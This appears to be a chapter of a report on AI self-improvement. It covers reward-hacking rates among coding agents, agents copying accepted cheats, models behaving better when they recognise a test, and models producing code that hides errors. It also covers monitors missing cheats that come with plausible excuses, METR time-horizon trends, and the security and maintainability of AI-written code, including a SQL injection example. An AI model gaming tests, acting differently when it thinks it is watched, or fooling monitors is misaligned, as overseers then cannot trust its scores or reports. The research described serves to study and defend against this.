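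Newer models do better still on a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The two strongest models on general benchmarks, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, are among those that cheat least, so the link between ability and cheating in *ImpossibleBench* does not always hold. The gap between companies suggests that how a developer trains its models strongly affects how often they cheat.

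A low cheating rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an unfinished benchmark full of tempting loopholes. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, but Opus 5.5, which had matched it on Gray Swan's test, cheated in about 30%.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts than Fable 5.1 even without the line, but its scores on obvious tests may overstate the improvement. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

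Anthropic's own audits also found signs of this awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that the card gives almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic admitted in its assessment that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

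### How false gains could stall the loop

AI agents now do machine-learning engineering, often with a single test score as the measure of success. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) point out in *RewardHackingAgents* that an agent can raise this score by compromising the evaluation instead of improving the model. In a self-improvement loop, a company would keep that change, build the next round on it, and use the same score to choose the next change.

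The formula for training applies here too. Suppose 5% of the changes that agents propose are real improvements and 1% are cheats that pass the check. One in six accepted changes is then a cheat. If real improvements become harder to find and fall to 1% while cheats stay at 1%, half of the accepted changes are cheats. The check would become less reliable as progress became harder, and the recorded scores would keep rising.

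Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind experiment in which a hundred agents worked on mathematical problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. According to tbreak, they had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a flaw in the grading software around Lean. The agents then used the flaw to get false proofs of the remaining 34 accepted in 27 minutes. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent ones. About 24% of the agents audited the false proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

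*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how such cheating spreads. About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. The agents worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench* under an explicit rule against special-casing or changing the tests.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record but not the sentence. Describing the selection process to agents in an automated loop could have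 the same effect.

Among agents that saw a cheat in the record that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These experiments are a severe test, because honest code always failed and a teammate's cheat was the only working example. The habit also faded quickly when agents could no longer see the cheat. When agents stayed in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. On the second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied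 an accepted cheat in 84 attempts, and it reported the faulty test each time. Cheating would be harder to undo if accepted work entered the next model's training data, but Vaid did not test this.

### What limits the damage

One remedy is to hide the tests. When Zhong and colleagues did so, cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks fell too. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance, but they could still special-case the tests. Hidden tests also become less reliable over a long self-improvement loop. If a company tries thousands of changes and always keeps the ones that score best on the same hidden tests, it will gradually select for changes that fit the quirks of those tests, even if no agent sees them.

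Clearer tasks help as well. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though the rate fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Some apparent cheating is a reasonable reading of a vague request. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would measure "your ability", and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five attempts.

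AI reviewers catch many cheats, but they are weaker on realistic code. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models acting as monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42 to 65% of those on SWE-bench tasks. Some cheats got through because the agent offered a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions. Vaid's AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated, which suggests that a system should remove rejected work as well as label it. METR warns that penalising models in training for the cheating a monitor detects also teaches them to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and it suggests repairing the loophole instead.

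AI research has continued to speed up. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. METR argued in 2025 that reward hacking might hold back safety research more than capability research, because capability research has firmer measures, such as how fast a program runs. But o3 wrote its fake graphics program for a task measured this way, so such measures are firm only if they are taken where the agent can't interfere.

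In much of AI development, someone eventually notices a false gain. A false speed-up disappears when the company uses the code in a full training run, and customers notice if a model is good only at tests. False gains are therefore unlikely to accumulate unnoticed for many generations, though each one wastes time and computing power until somebody finds it. Anthropic's lost training days and month-long freeze are examples. Such losses could grow if AI keeps increasing the supply of training environments faster than people and models can check them.

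## How fast has measured coding ability grown?

Cheating distorts some coding scores, but it can't explain how much they have risen. METR re-scores runs in which it finds cheating, and the time horizon it measures still grew from minutes in 2024 to about a working week in late 2026. No public measure of coding ability had clearly levelled off by then, except on tests where models already answered nearly every question correctly. The pace of growth is better established than any single score, but most of the evidence comes from well-defined tasks that a computer can mark.

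### SWE-bench, from 2% to saturation

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs that people have already fixed. It uses 2,294 fixes from 12 open-source Python projects, with each project restored to its state just before the fix. The model receives that code and the original bug report, and writes a change without seeing the grading tests. A scoring program then runs the tests that failed before the real fix and passed after it, and older tests that should still pass. The model gets credit only if all of them pass.

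When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved about 2% of it. In August 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators published SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that people had screened to remove unclear bug reports and unfair tests. GPT-4o scored 33% on these, twice its score on the full set, so part of the early rise came from removing flawed tasks. Aaron Staley, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), put the record at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%.

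The top of that range is hard to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and judged that about 59% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that would reject some correct fixes, for example by requiring a function name that the bug report never mentioned. A model can pass such a test by guessing the detail or by remembering the original fix, which has been on the public internet for years. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, a problem called contamination. Scores above roughly 84% may therefore reflect luck or memory as much as skill. Maintainers would also turn down roughly half of the passing fixes by recent agents, according to METR's *Notes* (2026).

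SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, is a deliberately hard benchmark of 1,865 longer tasks from 41 projects, some of them private to make memorising harder. The best models solved about 23% at first. OpenAI reported 56% for GPT-5.2 that December, and Anthropic reported 78% for Mythos Preview the following April. Some of the gain over those seven months comes from the software around the model, because Scale AI had run the models in a common scaffold, whereas the companies chose their own.

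### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon translates into a particular amount of work, unlike a benchmark percentage, because METR measures each task by how long it takes a person.

According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), about four people typically make a timed attempt at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version of the test it released in January 2026, so it relied on an expert's figure for each of those.

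METR then fits the success curve introduced earlier, p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), to the model's results. For a model with a 50% horizon h of two hours and a steepness b of 1, the curve predicts an 89% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 80% on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

The 50% figure is an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives an agent a two-hour job may therefore gain little from asking it to try again.

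To see how much its estimate depends on the choice of tasks, METR repeatedly draws a random sample from its tasks and results, fits the curve again and reports the range that contains 95% of the estimates. This range becomes very wide when a model solves nearly everything, because only a few tasks then determine the curve's position.

### From minutes to a working week

The estimates below up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-measured older models on a larger set of tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last row is METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview.

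| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2–7 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
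| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) over m months. With a doubling time of seven months, which METR found for 2019 to 2025, it grows by a factor of 3.3 in one year and 11 in two. With a doubling time of four months, the factors are 8 and 64. Mythos Preview came a little over 13 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from one hour, the horizon would have reached just under four hours by April 2026 at the slower pace and about ten hours at the faster pace, but the measured horizon was at least 16 hours.

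The doubling time depends on the starting date and the set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports 196 days over the whole period, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The previous task set gave 165 and 109 days for the last two periods. The new set gives shorter times because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5.

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced METR's replacement set, which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the results, which is that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and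 that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

Half is a low standard for most work, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Setting the chance of success to 80% in the curve gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If b is 0.6, which means success falls off more gradually, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

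Real models are in this range or beyond it. tdo listed METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of between five and six. METR first estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 14 hours 30 minutes half the time and tasks of 1 hour 3 minutes 80% of the time, a ratio of nearly 14. A correction in March lowered the first figure to about 12 hours, or a day and a half of work.

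The widening ratio could mean that reliability was falling behind, but METR warns against treating the two horizons as separate measurements, because the curve has only two parameters. If a new model does no better on short tasks but starts to solve some very long ones, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the model didn't get worse at any task. Some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, but horizons at such high success rates can't yet be measured. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with hardly any errors in the tasks themselves.

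### Has any series bent?

People have expected a slowdown several times. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that very fast progress might have brought eight-hour horizons by then, and that GPT-5 had fallen far short. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, gave a best guess that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of companies' computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. The post put the doubling time at about 3.5 months. METR's November figure was nearly the same, so growth had not slowed in 2026.

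Forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, roughly a working week. By March she considered this forecast much too conservative.

The best argument that growth had slowed came from the 80% horizon. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* thought this horizon had risen quickly while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, then returned to its older, slower rate of growth after o3. Others suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar and that it has seen no sign of the exponential growth slowing.

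The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice the earlier rate, according to Epoch AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement about doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. METR estimates that growth on Anthropic's internal version of the index also sped up, by a factor of 1.9 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

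Small differences on this scale mean little. Epoch AI has published scores of both 166 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and how models rank depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra two points ahead of the older Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

A newer series has accelerated far more sharply. OpenAI measured how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text from its own codebase that was kept out of their training. The measure is log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by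 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. The steeper line covers less than a year of models from one company.

The ECI shows no equally large jump, which is puzzling. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers published as a hypothesis in December: models differ in how much they benefit from writing more text. A perplexity test scores predictions directly, while most benchmarks let a model reason at length before it answers. If the newest models gained less from that reasoning than earlier ones did, their better predictions would raise benchmark scores less.

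### Few long tasks, and mostly tidy ones

Time horizon estimates are least certain for long tasks, which matter most for forecasts. *Time Horizon 1.1* had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 such software tasks at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A few more successes or failures would have moved Opus 4.6's time horizon by many hours.

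Errors in the human times affect individual horizons much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for the small number of people per task, their failed attempts and the guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. METR suspects that its horizons are instead too high, because its contractors were new to the code and someone who knew it would have finished sooner. An error that grew with the length of the task could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had put stronger people on the harder tasks, and METR acknowledges that its estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025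 could be wrong if it misjudged the long tasks.

Each doubling also does not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how much harder longer tasks are for AI, and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through this easier range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in that period. It does not exaggerate later growth in this way, because difficulty rises steadily again beyond 30 minutes.

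Scaffolds seem to matter less here than on SWE-bench. When METR moved from its own evaluation software to another system, o3's horizon on the old tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, small changes compared with the growth over the same years. Cheating can matter more, as METR (2026) found in June when its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. METR had detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model on the same scaffold. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

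The most serious doubt is whether any of these tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's older tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions and an automatic score. Companies can train models on anything with an automatic score. So to avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies' own, which it says is hard. Longer tasks also aren't always harder. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, even though expensive jobs presumably take longer.

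METR's November update therefore includes some work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar gap with tasks from its own office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

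Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The comparison is rough, because the larger horizon in each comparison is an extrapolation and employees don't give agents a random sample of their work. A constant gap would matter less than its size suggests, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated one did. If that continued, progress on benchmarks would carry over less and less to the work of building AI, though four months of data from one company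 can't establish such a trend.

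## Is AI-written code good enough to build on?

Passing tests shows that code works in the cases the tests cover. The code also needs to be secure and easy for other programmers and agents to understand and change. AI has become much better at writing code that works, but the evidence is mixed on whether it has improved as much in these other ways. This matters for self-improvement because companies build each new model partly with software from the last one, so code that works today but is hard to change could slow the development of every later model.

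Suppose the shop from the earlier examples lets customers look up their orders by name, and the program builds its database request like this:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

This works for most names. But if someone types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. It then returns everybody's orders. Programmers call this SQL injection. A test that looks up a few ordinary customers won't reveal the weakness.

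Other faults do no harm until the code has to change. The shop's website and its invoicing program might each contain a copy of the 10% discount. If the shop raises the discount to 15% and a programmer finds only one copy, the shop will bill customers a different price from the one on its website.

### Security since the first assistants

In 2021 Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where a careless programmer might introduce a well-known security weakness, and asked Copilot to continue. Copilot produced 1,689 complete programs, and the researchers judged about 40% of them vulnerable, using a code scanner and their own inspection. They had deliberately picked risky situations, so the figure doesn't estimate how much of Copilot's ordinary output was vulnerable.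 They also didn't give the same programs to people, so the study doesn't show whether human programmers would have done better.

They also varied a single database task to see what affected the result, and the code already in the file had the strongest influence. Copilot was more likely to write a query open to SQL injection if there was already one nearby, and a safe query if the existing one was safe. We would expect this from a model trained to continue text, and it means that bad code can spread. Copilot did improve, though, and when Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the Python part of the experiment in 2023, the vulnerable share fell from about 37% to 27%.

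In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 participants security-related tasks, such as encrypting text and querying a database. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without it. On the encryption task, 67% of those with the assistant wrote a correct solution, compared with 79% of those without it. The assisted group wrote less secure code on most of the tasks but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their requests tended to write safer code.

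The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points. *Lost at C*, an experiment from the same year with 58 students, found a much smaller effect. Students using an assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most about 10% higher than the others. The early studies establish that assistants often suggested insecure code, but not that programmers who used them wrote much less secure programs.

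Newer models have improved less at writing secure code than at writing code that works. Veracode, a company that sells security scanning, tested more than 100 models in 2025 on 80 tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution. The models chose the insecure one 45% of the time, and larger or newer models were generally no better. Veracode's update in spring 2026 found almost the same average. Some models did better, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which reasons before it answers and chose the secure solution about 70% of the time in late 2025.

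*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) gave agents a harder test, with 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure, so about five in six of the working solutions had a security hole. The problem remained when the requests included hints about the likely vulnerability. But the benchmark contains only features that human programmers had originally implemented insecurely, so it shows that agents made many of the same mistakes as people, not which of them writes safer code overall.

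By 2026 models were also very good at finding security holes when asked. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within the first weeks of a project called Glasswing. The limiting step then became fixing holes rather than finding them. With unit tests, too, models were better at finding faults than at avoiding them. A company can therefore make AI-written code safer by having a model attack it before release, even if the model that wrote it left holes in it.

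### What maintainers turn down

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into the official version. They reject working code if it is badly organised, doesn't follow the project's conventions or will be hard to maintain.

In August 2025, METR tested whether AI-written code that passes tests is also ready to merge. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of it ready to merge. Common faults included missing tests, thin documentation and poor formatting. Fixing a passing solution would have taken a person about 26 minutes on average, roughly a third of the time needed to do the whole task by hand. The agent's work could still have been useful, but the test score overstated how much of the job was finished.

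As mentioned earlier, METR's larger study from March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, found that maintainers would turn down about half of the passing fixes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, for example, the model would score 50%.

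Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. They also rose almost ten points a year more slowly, though METR is much less certain of that result. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, despite passing the tests. Others worked but were poorly written.

The agents had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor can normally respond to them. Many of the rejected fixes might have needed only one more round of revision. The newest agents in the study also date from late 2025. The result is good evidence that test scores overstate how much finished work agents produce, but it doesn't establish a limit on what they can do.

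### What happens when the code has to change

*Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to build on. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional programmers. In the first phase, people added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant, which cut the median time by about 31%. In the second, new participants extended the resulting code without AI and without choosing whose code they received. Those who received AI-assisted code were no slower than those who received code written without AI, and the code they wrote was no worse.

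This study is the most direct evidence that AI assistance doesn't necessarily produce messy code. But it covers only one handover of a small application, and people still chose and checked every suggestion. It would not show problems that build up gradually.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, November 2025) looked for such problems by comparing changes over time in two groups of open-source projects. One group was 807 projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, identified from the configuration files it leaves behind. The other was 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of it. In the first month after adoption, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain had disappeared, but warnings from an automatic code checker stayed about 30% higher and a measure of code complexity stayed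 about 41% higher.

Part of that increase reflects the projects' size, since more code tends to produce more warnings. He and colleagues also found that projects with more warnings and greater complexity later added code more slowly, which suggests that the early burst held back later work. This link is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups, because a team that is losing interest in a project may stop both tidying it and adding to it. The projects adopted Cursor in 2024 and early 2025, when it was mostly an assistant rather than an agent.

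Orlanski and colleagues tested newer models, working without people, in *SlopCodeBench* (2026). An agent writes a program to a specification, then has to extend its own code to meet a series of new requirements. Across 20 problems with 93 stages in total, none of the 11 models completed a whole problem, and the best fully passed only 17.2% of the stages. The share of redundant or duplicated code rose over time in about 90% of the runs, and in 80% the program's complexity became more concentrated in a few tangled functions. By contrast, 20 open-source projects maintained by people showed no such trend.

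Agents told to write cleaner code started with better code, but it still deteriorated at each stage. An agent under test has little reason to reorganise a program, since tidying doesn't improve its score at the current stage and could break something that works. People who maintain software for years have more reason to tidy it because they expect to keep working on it. The comparison with established projects may also make human-written code look better than it typically is, because projects that became unmanageable are less likely to have survived.

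Agents also tend to write new code where they could reuse existing code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and people, and found more redundancy in the agents' work. Reviewers nevertheless responded to the agents' work in a more neutral or positive tone, which suggests that duplication is easy to miss in review. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* that, in companies with old software, agents without special management used the firm's existing code less than 60% of the time. That figure comes from DesignVerse, a vendor with an interest in the problem, and it doesn't show that agents are worse than human programmers without a matching figure for them.

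Tests tend to miss these problems as programs grow. Sion and April cite work on SpecBench, a benchmark in which leading agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but failed hidden tests that combined several features. The gap between visible and hidden test results widened as the amount of code increased.

### Do newer models fail more quietly?

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds credit-risk models, argued in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026 that coding assistants were getting worse. He wrote that older models made mistakes that crashed the program or at least produced an error, while newer ones more often produced code that ran but gave a wrong answer.

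To test this, Twiss wrote a short program that tried to add 1 to a column of data that didn't exist. He gave the program and its error message to nine versions of OpenAI's models, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without any commentary. No code could fix the error, because the data was missing. GPT-4 usually added a check that would report the problem, or ignored the instruction not to comment and explained that the column was missing. GPT-4.1 mostly wrote code to list the columns that did exist. GPT-5 added 1 to the row numbers instead every time, so the new program ran without errors but produced meaningless numbers.

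Twiss suspected that companies had trained their models on whether users accepted the code. Inexperienced users accept code that runs, so such training would reward a model for hiding errors. He had no direct evidence of this, but the mechanism is plausible. The agents that loosened their own tests behaved similarly.

However, the experiment can't support Twiss's broader claim that quality reached a plateau in 2025 and then declined. It used one broken program, and the ban on commentary ruled out the models' best response. The column's name, "index_value", also made the row numbers a plausible guess. Nor does the claim fit the rise in every major measure of coding ability since then. The much lower cheating rates of the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that developers can also train models not to cheat.

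His narrower point still holds. As models stop making mistakes that crash programs, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that nobody notices immediately. If in a thousand tasks an assistant makes 80 mistakes that crash programs and 20 that go unnoticed at first, and its successor makes 5 and 15, the unnoticed share rises from 20% to 75% even though there are fewer of both kinds. Users who judge a tool by its visible errors will then trust it too much, as Perry and colleagues' participants did.

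Mistakes that don't trigger an error are particularly harmful in AI research. If code that prepares training data or scores an experiment uses the wrong column, the experiment still finishes and produces a number. Researchers may then drop a good idea or pursue a bad one.

### What Anthropic and Google report from inside

In a June 2026 account, Anthropic distinguishes code that works from code that another engineer can understand and build on. To assess whether code works, Anthropic measured how often Claude succeeded in real sessions with its staff. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

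In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

A rise of 50 points is too large to be mostly noise, but Claude graded the sessions itself, counting one as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. Sion and April cite research showing that language models favour their own output when grading, which could inflate the success rates. This bias could also inflate the rise if newer models' work looks more convincing to the grader. Staff also choose which tasks to give Claude, and the mix changed over the period.

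The correction rate is also an imperfect measure of quality. Anthropic's staff now correct Claude or take over from it less often, most likely because it makes fewer mistakes. But people who read less of the code will also correct it less, and a mistake found a month later won't be counted in the original session. A better check would be to follow AI-written changes for several months and count how many cause an incident or need rewriting.

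Anthropic offers its staff's opinion on whether others can build on the code. Many of them, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code at the company in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The company expects it to be better within a year. Its engineers know the code well and can compare it with what they used to write, so their view deserves some weight. But they work for the company that sells Claude, and like the programmers in Borg and colleagues' experiment, they have seen the code only in its first months.

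Claude now also reviews every proposed change at Anthropic before it can be merged. When the company checked the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, it found that this review would have caught about a third of them. That is a substantial gain, because skilled engineers had written those bugs and let them through. The other two thirds would still have reached users, and the review's value also depends on how often it raises false alarms. Future bugs may also differ from past ones, because Claude writes most of the new code and could miss in review what it missed while writing. Sion and April's experiment is mildly reassuring on this point, since a fresh copy of the same model did about as well as a model from another company.

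Google gives less detail about quality. It announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved this code (Google, 2026). Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improvement research, reports that the share has since passed 75% of production code, but that only 11.9% of pull requests involved very little human interaction.

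The first percentage counts code, while the second counts proposed changes, which can be one line long or thousands. A person may also get involved to explain what a change is for rather than to repair bad code. So the low figure means that Google's engineers still take an active part in most changes, but not that most of the AI's code is poor. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise concludes that humans remain involved as parts of AI research become automated.

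A high share of AI-written code is weak evidence of that code's value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce "lots of very low value code" with little effort. A reader objected that this would require the quality of committed code to collapse, even though good companies hold their developers responsible for what they submit. But well-written code can still have little value. Anthropic's staff use Claude to build exploratory tools that nobody would have made before, and the company's leaders have put Claude's share of code at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

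### Could messy code stall AI development?

Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work that today's shortcuts create later. It slows people down because they have to understand a tangled program before they can change it safely. Agents read much faster, but they can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, and they may miss a second copy of a rule in a file they never opened. They also tend to continue the style of the code they find, as Copilot did with insecure database queries.

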